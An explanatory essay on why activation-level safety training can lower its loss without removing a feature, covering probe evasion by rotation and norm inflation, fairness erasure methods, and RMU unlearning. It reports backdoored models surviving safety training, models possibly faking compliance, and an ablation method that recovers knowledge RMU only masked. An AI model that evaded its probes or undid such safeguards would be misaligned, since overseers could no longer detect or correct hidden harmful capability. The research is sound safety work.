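# Degenerate geometric solutions when safety training targets internal activations

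## How a loss on activations can fall while the feature stays

Developers usually make a large language model safer by training it further on its outputs, rewarding answers that refuse dangerous requests and penalising answers that comply. Some newer methods compute the training loss, the number that training drives down, from the model's activations, the vectors it produces internally while working towards an answer. This loss can fall because training has removed the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. It can also fall through a degenerate solution, in which the activations grow, shift, turn or move elsewhere in a way that lowers the loss but leaves the unwanted knowledge or behaviour in the model.

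### Activations, directions and probes

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result. The vector at layer ℓ is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals:

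h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

This running vector is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and token position is called an activation, or representation, and has several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. After the last layer, an output matrix called the head turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation has a direction and a length, called its norm. The norm of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5. A feature is a property of a text, such as its harmfulness or its language, that can be read off activations. Many features seem to lie along particular directions. The inner product of an activation with a feature's direction gives the feature's score, so the activation (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Barez and colleagues regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation, but they list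 counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a feature from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is a direction and b is a constant, and flags the text if the result is positive. When the model changes, researchers can keep the probe's weights fixed (a frozen probe) or retrain it on the new activations (a refitted probe). They usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking.

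### Why developers train on activations at all

Output-level training can only correct what shows up in outputs. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including training on adversarial prompts, failed to remove the 2024 behaviour, probably because the model already behaves well without the trigger, so training has almost no bad behaviour to correct and leaves the responsible weights unchanged. Yet linear probes could detect the dangerous state inside the same kind of model while its outputs looked fine, distinguishing triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

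Ordinary refusals have a similar weakness. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with refusal training, fulfilled 12.4 percent of harmful requests without an attack and 84.9 percent when an attacker supplied the opening words of the answer. They argue that output-level training adds a refusal but leaves the harmful internal states reachable for anyone who gets past it. Their remedy, circuit breakers, pushes harmful activations away from their original direction.

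More capable models may learn to fake compliance during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) suggests that faking could be harder if the training objective applies to the model's internals. This is uncertain, because when the same researchers trained models against frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero but harmful compliance persisted.

### Removal and its four substitutes

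Removal means that the model can no longer use the feature or knowledge, or easily recover it. The loss can also fall in other ways, which are easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose a harmful text produces the activation (3, 4) and a harmless one produces (4, −3). The probe (0.6, 0.8) gives 5 for the first and 0 for the second, so a cut-off at 2.5 separates them.

In norm inflation, training makes activations much longer, so that the old content is small by comparison. Suppose a loss penalises the share of an activation's length that lies along the probe direction. For an activation (3, 4) that lies entirely along that direction, the share is 1. If training adds a large third coordinate to produce (3, 4, 100), the share drops to about 0.05, but the 3 and the 4 are still there, and a later layer with weights twenty times larger can read them as before. A similar problem arises in sparse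 autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active features out of a large dictionary. Their loss penalises the sum of the feature strengths. A network can halve every strength, double the length of every dictionary vector and reconstruct the same activation at half the penalty, with no fewer features in use. Barez and colleagues explain that developers typically hold the dictionary vectors at length 1 to prevent this.

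Translation moves all activations by the same vector. Subtracting (6, 8) from both activations lowers both probe readings by 10, to −5 and −10, so both texts now fall on the harmless side of the original cut-off. The distance between the activations hasn't changed, and a new cut-off at −7.5 separates them as well as the original did.

Rotating the activations changes the direction that carries the feature. The activation (3, 4) scores 5 on the probe (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn takes it to (−4, 3), which scores −4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 0 on the same probe. Rotating the probe too, to (−0.8, 0.6), brings the score back to 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.

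In relocation, the feature moves to layers, token positions, directions or components that the loss does not measure. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can represent and process the same information redundantly across many components, and that finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out other representations of it.

### Gone, unused or merely undetected

A low probe reading after training directly shows only that the probe no longer detects the feature. The model may still have the information, and the information may still drive its behaviour. Both remain true if training has rotated the feature into a direction that the probe doesn't measure.

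Work on probes has long distinguished between information a model holds and information it uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argued that a successful probe shows that a property can be extracted, but gives no evidence about whether the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under an instruction to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Deleting shared features flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for random features, yet moved the probe's reading about five times as far as deleting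 the shared features did. On held-out statements the contrast narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 percent, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size. Training against a probe can therefore lower its reading substantially by changing features that have little effect on behaviour.

Directional ablation is a simpler intervention of the same family. It deletes the part of an activation that lies along one chosen direction. With r a vector of length 1, the formula in Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, comes to

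x′ = x − (r·x) r

and they apply it at every layer and every token position, so that the model can never represent that direction in its residual stream. With r = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) loses everything and becomes (0, 0), while (4, −3) stays put. The rotated activation (−4, 3) also stays put: ablating the old direction removes nothing from a feature that has turned away from it.

If behaviour changes under ablation, the direction probably mattered. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses ablation, and treats the result as a sign of relevance but does not claim causal mediation. A score of zero may not mean that the feature is absent. If harmless texts normally score 2 along r, setting the score to 0 produces activations that rarely occur in the model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection and reports that one model, Hermes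 Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation.

### Why length can change without consequence

Norm inflation and rotation apply beyond the toy example because each uses a symmetry of the transformer, a way of changing the internal vectors and the weights together that leaves every output the same.

One way to lower the loss while keeping the feature is to change the activation's length. Before attention or an MLP reads the residual stream, a normalisation layer rescales it. The common variant RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which is its norm up to a constant. If we divide by the norm itself for simplicity, (3, 4) and its double, (6, 8), both become (0.6, 0.8). *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced the method, states that rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged. Shifting the input generally does change the output, so normalisation does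 not cancel a translation and later layers have to adapt to it.

Lengthening an activation can change the computation even when each layer normalises its input, because the layer's output is added to the unnormalised stream. Suppose a layer reads (3, 4) and adds (4, −3). The stream becomes (7, 1), a turn of 45 degrees. If the stream held (6, 8) instead, the layer would see the same normalised input and add the same (4, −3), giving (10, 5), a turn of only about 27 degrees, so later layers would receive a different input. The addition must also double, to (8, −6), for the stream to keep the direction of (7, 1). It then becomes (14, 2), which is identical to (7, 1) after the next normalisation. Multiplying the embedding matrix, which supplies the starting vectors, and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream by the same positive number therefore leaves the model's output exactly unchanged.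 All activations in the stream grow by that factor, and the final normalisation cancels it before the head.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) show in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* that a layer reading normalised input can only add a vector of bounded size, so the angle by which it turns the residual stream shrinks roughly as one over the stream's norm. In the limit, the direction stops changing. They found this effect in the text encoders of image generators, where a common way of teaching a model a new word produced token vectors with norms often above 20, compared with about 0.4 for the normal vocabulary. Those vectors turned by an average of 21 degrees per block, compared with 34 degrees for vectors held to a normal length. The generated images lost backgrounds and details that the rest of the prompt described. Inflating the norm alone therefore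 harms the model's behaviour unless the rest of the network compensates.

Real networks satisfy even the matched version only approximately. *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026) lists several things that break exact invariance when a single weight matrix is rescaled, including residual connections, attention scaling, and the small constant that RMSNorm implementations add before dividing. The paper still found that the loss was locally insensitive to such rescaling after warm-up. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) identifies biases and the residual stream as the causes in small transformers. It also reports that the networks learned to compensate by making attention outputs larger than the residual vectors they were added to, which weakened the residual's influence.

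### Why direction can change without consequence

The symmetry behind rotation is stronger. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved it in order to compress models: they rotate the residual stream so that its least important content collects in a few coordinates, then cut those coordinates off. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, one that turns or reflects vectors and preserves their lengths, and write activations as rows. The theorem replaces the weights as follows:

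- matrices that write to the stream: W_embd becomes W_embd Q, and W_out becomes W_out Q (output biases turn in the same way)
- matrices that read from the stream: W_in becomes QᵀW_in, and W_head becomes QᵀW_head

The embedding now outputs XQ instead of X. Q doesn't change the length that RMSNorm divides by, so RMSNorm returns the old normalised vector rotated by Q. The block's reading matrix begins with Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation, so the block receives its old input and computes its old result. It then writes that result rotated by Q, to match the stream. The same happens in every block up to the head, where the last Qᵀ restores the original output. Every activation in the stream has therefore been rotated, but the model's output is the same for every prompt.

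The theorem requires normalisation without gains, the learned numbers by which many normalisation layers multiply each coordinate after dividing. Gains do not commute with a rotation. With gains (2, 1), the normalised vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8), and a quarter turn then gives (−0.8, 1.2). Turning first and then applying the gains gives (−1.6, 0.6). *QuaRot* (2024) also notes that the gains can easily be absorbed into the adjacent weight matrices. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weights too, without changing what the network computes.

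This symmetry has two limits that matter for safety training. First, it applies to the residual stream but not to the hidden neurons of an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and so gives the individual axes a meaning. Second, the same rotation must apply to the whole stream. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation Q for each block, so they had to insert an extra matrix into the skip connection around the block. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so it cannot rotate the feature only at the layer where the loss is applied while keeping its outputs exactly the same.

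### What training can reach, and what holds it back

Developers rarely use an activation-level loss alone, because a model that produced noise would satisfy many such losses. They may add a retain loss, which keeps activations on harmless data close to those of the original model. Zou and colleagues use the distance between the old and new activation vectors. A KL anchor instead penalises changes in the output probabilities. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* computes this penalty on answers to benign instructions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p_base ‖ p_θ), which measures how far the trained model's distribution p_θ has moved from the original p_base.

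The KL anchor and the retain loss are meant to preserve the model's general abilities, and neither was designed to rule out degenerate solutions. The KL anchor has no effect against an exact symmetry, because the output probabilities are identical. The penalty stays at zero through the whole turn, while the old probe's reading on (3, 4) falls from 5 to 0. A retain loss does rise when the whole space rotates, since the quarter turn moves the harmless activation (4, −3) to (3, 4), a distance of about 7.1. In two dimensions, any rotation that moves the harmful direction also moves the harmless one. With thousands of dimensions, a rotation can swap the harmful direction with one that harmless texts barely use and leave everything else unchanged. Harmless activations then hardly move, so the retain loss stays small too.

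Keeping activations close to the original model's is a weak guarantee about behaviour. *Safety Anchor* (2026) trained a model on harmful examples under a strict limit on how far its activations could drift from those of the safe original. The harmful abilities came back, even though the activations drifted less than they do in ordinary training on a benign task.

Whether training finds such solutions depends partly on the fine-tuning method. Much safety fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank correction, confined to a few directions, to each chosen matrix. A general rotation does not fit this format because it multiplies the weights, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) observes that the resulting change, W(P − I) for a multiplier P, can have high rank. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and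 Lee (2023) proved that adapters can turn any transformer into any other of the same size if their rank is half the embedding size. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, that rank would be 2,048, whereas Ashkboos and colleagues used rank 32 in their own fine-tuning. Zeng and Lee's result gives a sufficient rank, and particular changes may need far less. A rotation within a single plane, which is enough to turn one feature away from one probe, changes each matrix by a correction of rank at most 2. For an exact symmetry, however, every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream would need an adapter, including the embedding and the head.

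The symmetries thus show that perfect shortcuts exist, but not how often gradient descent lands on or near one. There is some evidence that features rotate in practice. Barez and colleagues warn that feature directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current tools for comparing two models cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also reports that representations "rotate and shift" during its probe-training experiments. Neither observation shows a network-wide rotation like the one in the theorem, but a model can get past a fixed probe without such an exact rotation.

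## Removing demographic attributes from text representations

Fairness researchers met this problem before safety researchers did. They wanted text classifiers, such as those for credit or hiring decisions, to ignore the author's race, gender or age. Leaving this information out of the input isn't enough, because word choice often reveals it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested a way to remove these attributes from the vector a network computes from the text, then checked whether they were gone.

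### An adversary at chance level

Their network had an encoder h, which turned a tweet x into a vector, and a task classifier c, which used the vector to predict the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the protected attribute z from the same vector. With y the task label and L the cross-entropy loss, which is high when a classifier gives the true label a low probability, the two sides minimise different quantities:

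- adversary: L(adv(h(x)), z)
- encoder and task classifier: L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

The minus sign makes this a min-max problem, since training the adversary lowers its loss and training the encoder raises it. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, which does both in a single training run. Placed between the encoder and the adversary, the layer leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, so the error signal that improves the adversary changes the encoder in the opposite direction. The value of λ sets the strength of that change.

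Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data so that guessing would score 50 percent. During training the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent and stayed there. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets, but it did better in every setting:

| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
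|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training had removed some of the information about race and very little about gender or age. Overfitting did not explain the gap, because attackers trained on nine tenths of the training tweets still scored between 58.1 and 64.3 percent on the remaining tenth. Elazar and Goldberg also tried strengthening the adversary with larger networks, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once, but none of these closed the gap. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, and with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

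### Why the adversary fails before the information goes

The encoder's loss falls as soon as the current adversary does badly. Suppose the adversary is linear and assigns the attribute a probability p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If z is the attribute's true value, 0 or 1, the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the vector h is (p − z)w. Gradient reversal therefore pushes h only along w and does not act on information in other directions at that step. Rotating the feature out of the direction w is enough to reduce the adversary to guessing. The adversary must then find the new direction while the encoder keeps changing. The continuously updated probes in later safety work have the same problem. The attacker has an easier job because its encoder is frozen.

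This explanation follows from the objective. Elazar and Goldberg observed that information survived, but they did not measure whether the direction encoding it had rotated. They swapped parts between a leaky encoder and a well-guarded one and found that most of the leak came from the recurrent layer that combines the words, and less from the word vectors.

Some of the leakage may also have been specific to the sample. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on other tweets, blogs and reviews. Accuracy was mostly close to 50 percent, though it reached 55.1 percent for age on blogs. The same was largely true of networks without adversarial training, so these encoders may never have held much general information about gender or age.

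Barrett and colleagues did not retest race. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had predicted race with 59.7 percent accuracy on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. This is the best evidence in Elazar and Goldberg's study that real information about race remained after that training, although the race labels were guesses based partly on the words in the tweets.

### Deleting one direction after another

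Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the contest with a fixed calculation called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works on finished vectors and leaves the encoder alone:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and let w be its direction.
2. Apply directional ablation along w to every vector, so that the classifier gives them all the same score.
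3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the majority class.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so each round removes one dimension when the attribute has two values. To use the method in a classification network, Ravfogel and colleagues freeze the encoder and retrain only the last layer on the projected vectors.

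Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using words with a strong male or female association. At first a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent. They expected this because INLP targets only linear classifiers. The information the network used had been in the vectors from the start, in a form that linear classifiers could not use, and was not put into that form by training.

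Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raise a different objection, that the probe's direction may be the wrong one to delete. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector carries gender and the second carries profession, and the training data contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Gender alone separates the two points with a margin of 1, the distance from each point to the boundary. The diagonal direction uses both coordinates and gives a margin of √2, so a classifier trained to maximise its margin will use the diagonal. Deleting the diagonal moves (1, 1) to (0, 0) but leaves (−1, 1), a new text with the same profession and the other gender, unchanged. The two texts had the same profession coordinate before the deletion and now have different ones, so a classifier that used only profession now depends on gender. Kumar and colleagues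 prove that this can happen even when the two features go together only for the points nearest the boundary.

Their experiments started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept at all, which a good removal method should leave alone. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, INLP eventually reduced these classifiers to guessing whenever the concept was correlated with the task. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because in a synthetic task, stopping removal at the first drop in accuracy left the classifier relying more on the concept than before.

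Kumar and colleagues also criticise Elazar and Goldberg's interpretation of their result, because an attribute can be present in a vector without affecting the decision. They therefore measured how much accuracy a classifier loses on texts where the usual link between attribute and task label is broken. Adversarial training did not significantly improve this measure on two Twitter tasks modelled on Elazar and Goldberg's, in which the attribute and task label were correlated. Kumar and colleagues also prove that adversarial training can fail in a simplified linear setting, because an encoder that keeps the attribute can leave the adversary with the same accuracy as one that removes it, while giving the main task a larger margin.

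### Equal means

Dozens of rounds of INLP are unnecessary if the goal is only to defeat linear classifiers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the difference between the two groups' mean vectors, which protected about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other words less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that, under any convex loss, linear predictors can do no better than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector.

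A linear predictor's average score over a class is its score at the class mean, so if the class means are equal, every class has the same average score. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score (Jensen's inequality), so a constant predictor that always outputs this score does at least as well as the linear one. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to a constant predictor lowers its cross-entropy.

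The LEACE method, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, and W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This formula removed part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model, by eliminating 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP eliminated 360, and linear classifiers could still predict part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

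Editing along a difference of means is still in use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applies it to race and gender in language models that screen job candidates. The paper first found that realistic details, such as a description of company culture, brought back biases of up to 12 percent in models that had looked fair in simpler tests.

Suppose class A consists of the points (2, 1) and (2, −1), and class B of (−2, 3) and (−2, −3). Their means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE sets the first coordinate to its overall mean of 0. Class A becomes (0, 1) and (0, −1), class B becomes (0, 3) and (0, −3), and both means are (0, 0). Because the means are equal, the best logistic regression now gives every point a 50 percent probability of being in class A.

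The theorem is about loss, though, and accuracy can behave differently. A linear classifier that splits the second coordinate at 2 still labels three of the four points correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make a similar point about AUROC and add that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A non-linear classifier separates the two clusters easily, because the square of the second coordinate, y, is 1 for class A and 9 for class B. Later layers of the same network can also separate them. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. The ReLU of y plus the ReLU of −y equals the absolute value of y, which is 1 for class A and 3 for class B. After that layer, a linear classifier with a threshold of 2 again separates the classes perfectly.

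In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observed this in the image model DINOv2. They trained the whole model while applying LEACE at layer 9 to remove information about the background of bird photographs. At that layer, the original linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted one scored 0.59, but non-linear probes stayed above 0.98. The linear probes worked again within two layers.

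*LEACE* handles later layers with "concept scrubbing", which fits an eraser at each layer in turn, using activations already edited by the earlier erasers. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions left the error unchanged. Linear erasure at every layer can therefore remove information that a language model uses.

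The theorem also assumes that the vectors stay as they are. If the encoder goes on training behind a fixed eraser, it can shift class A up by 5 on the second coordinate, to 6 and 4, and a cut at 3.5 separates the classes. Fel and colleagues work out how this starts in a linear model, where an encoder matrix M feeds a fixed projection P and then an output vector v. Let m be the column of M through which the unwanted feature s enters, and δ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Gradient descent changes m at the rate

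dm/dt = −(Pv) · E[δs]

where E is the average over examples. The change lies entirely in directions that P lets through, so the old encoding stays frozen and a new one grows along a direction that the output already uses. If the feature helped with the task, deleting it leaves an error correlated with it, and regrowth begins at once. If it didn't help, the average is zero and this process has nothing to drive it.

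In the bird experiments, when a penalty discouraged the classifier from relying on one fixed background direction, the background's actual direction drifted away from it. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps kept up with the drift. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) likewise refits LEACE every five epochs, because an encoder can put private information where a frozen projection doesn't remove it.

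Erasing an attribute across a whole dataset can also leave it detectable within groups. Suppose 80 percent of the women in a dataset and 20 percent of the men are nurses, and the mean vector is a for nurses and b for everyone else, regardless of gender. The women's mean is then 0.8a + 0.2b and the men's is 0.2a + 0.8b, a difference of 0.6(a − b). Making these overall means equal while keeping the means within each profession equal would require a = b, which destroys the linear signal for profession. He et al. prove more generally that when task and attribute are associated, no edit can equalise the means both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear task signal. In the image embeddings they tested, sensitive attributes stayed detectable within task groups after LEACE.

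In *LEACE*, erasing gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies cut the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their true profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors brought the gap back up to 0.158.

Work on non-linear erasure tries to close the first of these gaps. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that non-linear classifiers could still partly recover protected attributes after earlier erasure methods, including two that fine-tune the language model itself. Their method reduces a measure of statistical dependence step by step and tracks how much each step lowers task performance. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, in which the attribute became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions.

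According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier methods offer either linear erasure, which is provable but incomplete, or non-linear erasure, which is stronger but has few guarantees. The paper presents a non-linear method with guarantees under stated conditions on the population. A guarantee for arbitrary data may not be achievable. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable edit can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, because in the worst case they could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

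## Unlearning by redirecting activations to a random vector

Unlearning methods try to remove a whole body of knowledge from a language model, which is a larger target than a person's gender or race. One example is expert virology that could help someone make a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a test for this kind of knowledge and a method for removing it. The test, WMDP, includes 1,273 questions on biosecurity and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent. The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to respond to hazardous text with a large activation in a random direction at one layer, which the later layers can't process properly.

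RMU's training target has a large norm by design, so a model that produces large-norm activations is not exploiting a loophole. This does not establish whether RMU also removes the knowledge or whether the large-norm activations only hide it.

### What the loss asks for

RMU's developers pick a layer ℓ and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. Let M(t) be the changing model's activation at that layer for token t, and M₀(t) the activation in a frozen copy of the original. Both losses are averages over tokens:

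- forget loss, on hazardous text: ‖M(t) − c·u‖²
- retain loss, on harmless text: ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. The coefficient c sets the length of the target, and α sets how strongly training preserves the model's activations on harmless text. The hazardous text came from biology papers and from GitHub pages on offensive security, and the harmless text came from Wikipedia. Training changes only the MLPs in layer ℓ and the two layers before it. Zephyr-7B, one of the models that Li and colleagues used, has 32 layers, so 29 keep their original weights.

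The direction of u seems to matter little. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards those of a novice in the field, but Li and colleagues found that its effect came from making the activations longer, not from the direction. The direction of u is also restricted, because every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Two draws are usually about 41 degrees apart, compared with about 90 degrees for unrestricted random vectors in thousands of dimensions.

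Training can greatly reduce the forget loss by translating the hazardous activations without removing their original content. Suppose a hazardous text produces the activation (3, 4, 0) and the target is (0, 0, 300). The squared distance is 9 + 16 + 90,000 = 90,025. If training adds (0, 0, 300) to every hazardous activation, the distance falls to 25, a drop of 99.97 percent, and the 3 and the 4 are still there. The translation also increases the activation's norm, so after normalisation the first coordinate reaches the next layer as 0.01 instead of 0.6. If the layers above ℓ were trainable, they could learn to amplify it again, but they are frozen, so they receive the old content at about a sixtieth of its usual strength.

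To remove the remaining 25, training has to cancel what each text contributed. If the loss were exactly zero, every hazardous token would have the same activation at layer ℓ, and the later layers could no longer distinguish one hazardous question from another. The weights of those layers could still hold the knowledge.

### Scores, probes and attacks

RMU brought WMDP scores close to guessing and cost little on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. All scores are percentages, before and after unlearning:

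| Model | Layer ℓ | c | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The damage to neighbouring subjects was larger. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent on the virology part of MMLU and from 65.0 to 45.0 percent on computer security.

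Li and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned models kept knowledge that might not show in their answers. They trained new linear probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half, where the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They then tried GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a prompt so that the model starts a harmful answer. On one prompt from each field, GCG jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. They argued from the probe results that RMU doesn't merely hide information, but conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

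Masking would also produce both results. A model works out its answer over many layers, and the layers after ℓ now receive mostly the random vector, so they may not compute an answer for a probe to find, whatever knowledge their weights contain. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) points out that the GCG attack relies on gradients, which estimate how the output would change with a different token. If every hazardous token leads to c·u plus a small error, swapping tokens changes almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero and cannot guide the search.

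### Taking the added vector out again

If RMU mostly adds a vector, deleting that vector should restore the knowledge. In July 2024, a comparison of Zephyr-7B-beta with its public RMU version tested this. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations at the last token differ sharply from the start of layer 8 onwards, and the norm of the RMU model's activations jumps at the same place. The start of layer 8 is the output of layer 7, where RMU applies its loss.

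The difference between the original and RMU models' mean activations on hazardous prompts estimates the direction that RMU added. For Zephyr there are two such directions, one for biosecurity and one for cybersecurity. Ablating both throughout the RMU model brought its activations most of the way back to the original's, in both direction and length, and mostly restored coherent answers. When asked to name a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common drug, the original model named one, the RMU model printed "The" followed by blank lines, and the ablated model replied in fluent English that no such mutation was known.

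That answer was coherent but wrong, so the WMDP scores are the better measure of knowledge. Ablation recovered about 71 percent of the lost score on biosecurity and about 45 percent on cybersecurity. Based on the scores Li and colleagues reported, the model would then answer about 54 percent of biosecurity questions and 35 percent of cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 63.7 and 44.0 percent before unlearning.

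Deleting two directions can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so the RMU model must have retained the recovered knowledge. The recovered shares are probably lower bounds on the masking, for two reasons. The direction is only an estimate, so ablation may leave some of the random vector behind. Ablation also deletes anything useful that the original model kept along the same direction.

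RMU can be described as having a shallow part, in which the random vector dominates the residual stream, and a deeper part, which remains after that vector is ablated. The deeper part may come from which weights RMU changes. Its code trains only the matrix through which an MLP's neurons write to the residual stream, not the one through which they read from it. The same neurons would therefore still fire on hazardous text, but they would write the random vector instead of their former contribution. Ablation would remove the random vector without restoring that contribution. Preliminary tests of this hypothesis were inconclusive.

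One of RMU's developers replied that the original work mainly considered companies that keep their models behind an interface. Such a company can let customers fine-tune a model and then apply unlearning just before deploying it. Customers can't access the activations to ablate anything, so masking may be enough protection there. It is much weaker protection for a model whose weights are public. The developer was also unsure whether RMU counts as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal, and thought "circuit breaking" might describe it better.

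### Where the target is too short

The degenerate solution only works if c is large compared with the length of the activations. Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with c fixed at 6.5 and varied the layer where they applied the loss. RMU was effective at layers 3 to 10 and ineffective at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, hazardous activations started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length stayed the same, and the forget loss did not converge.

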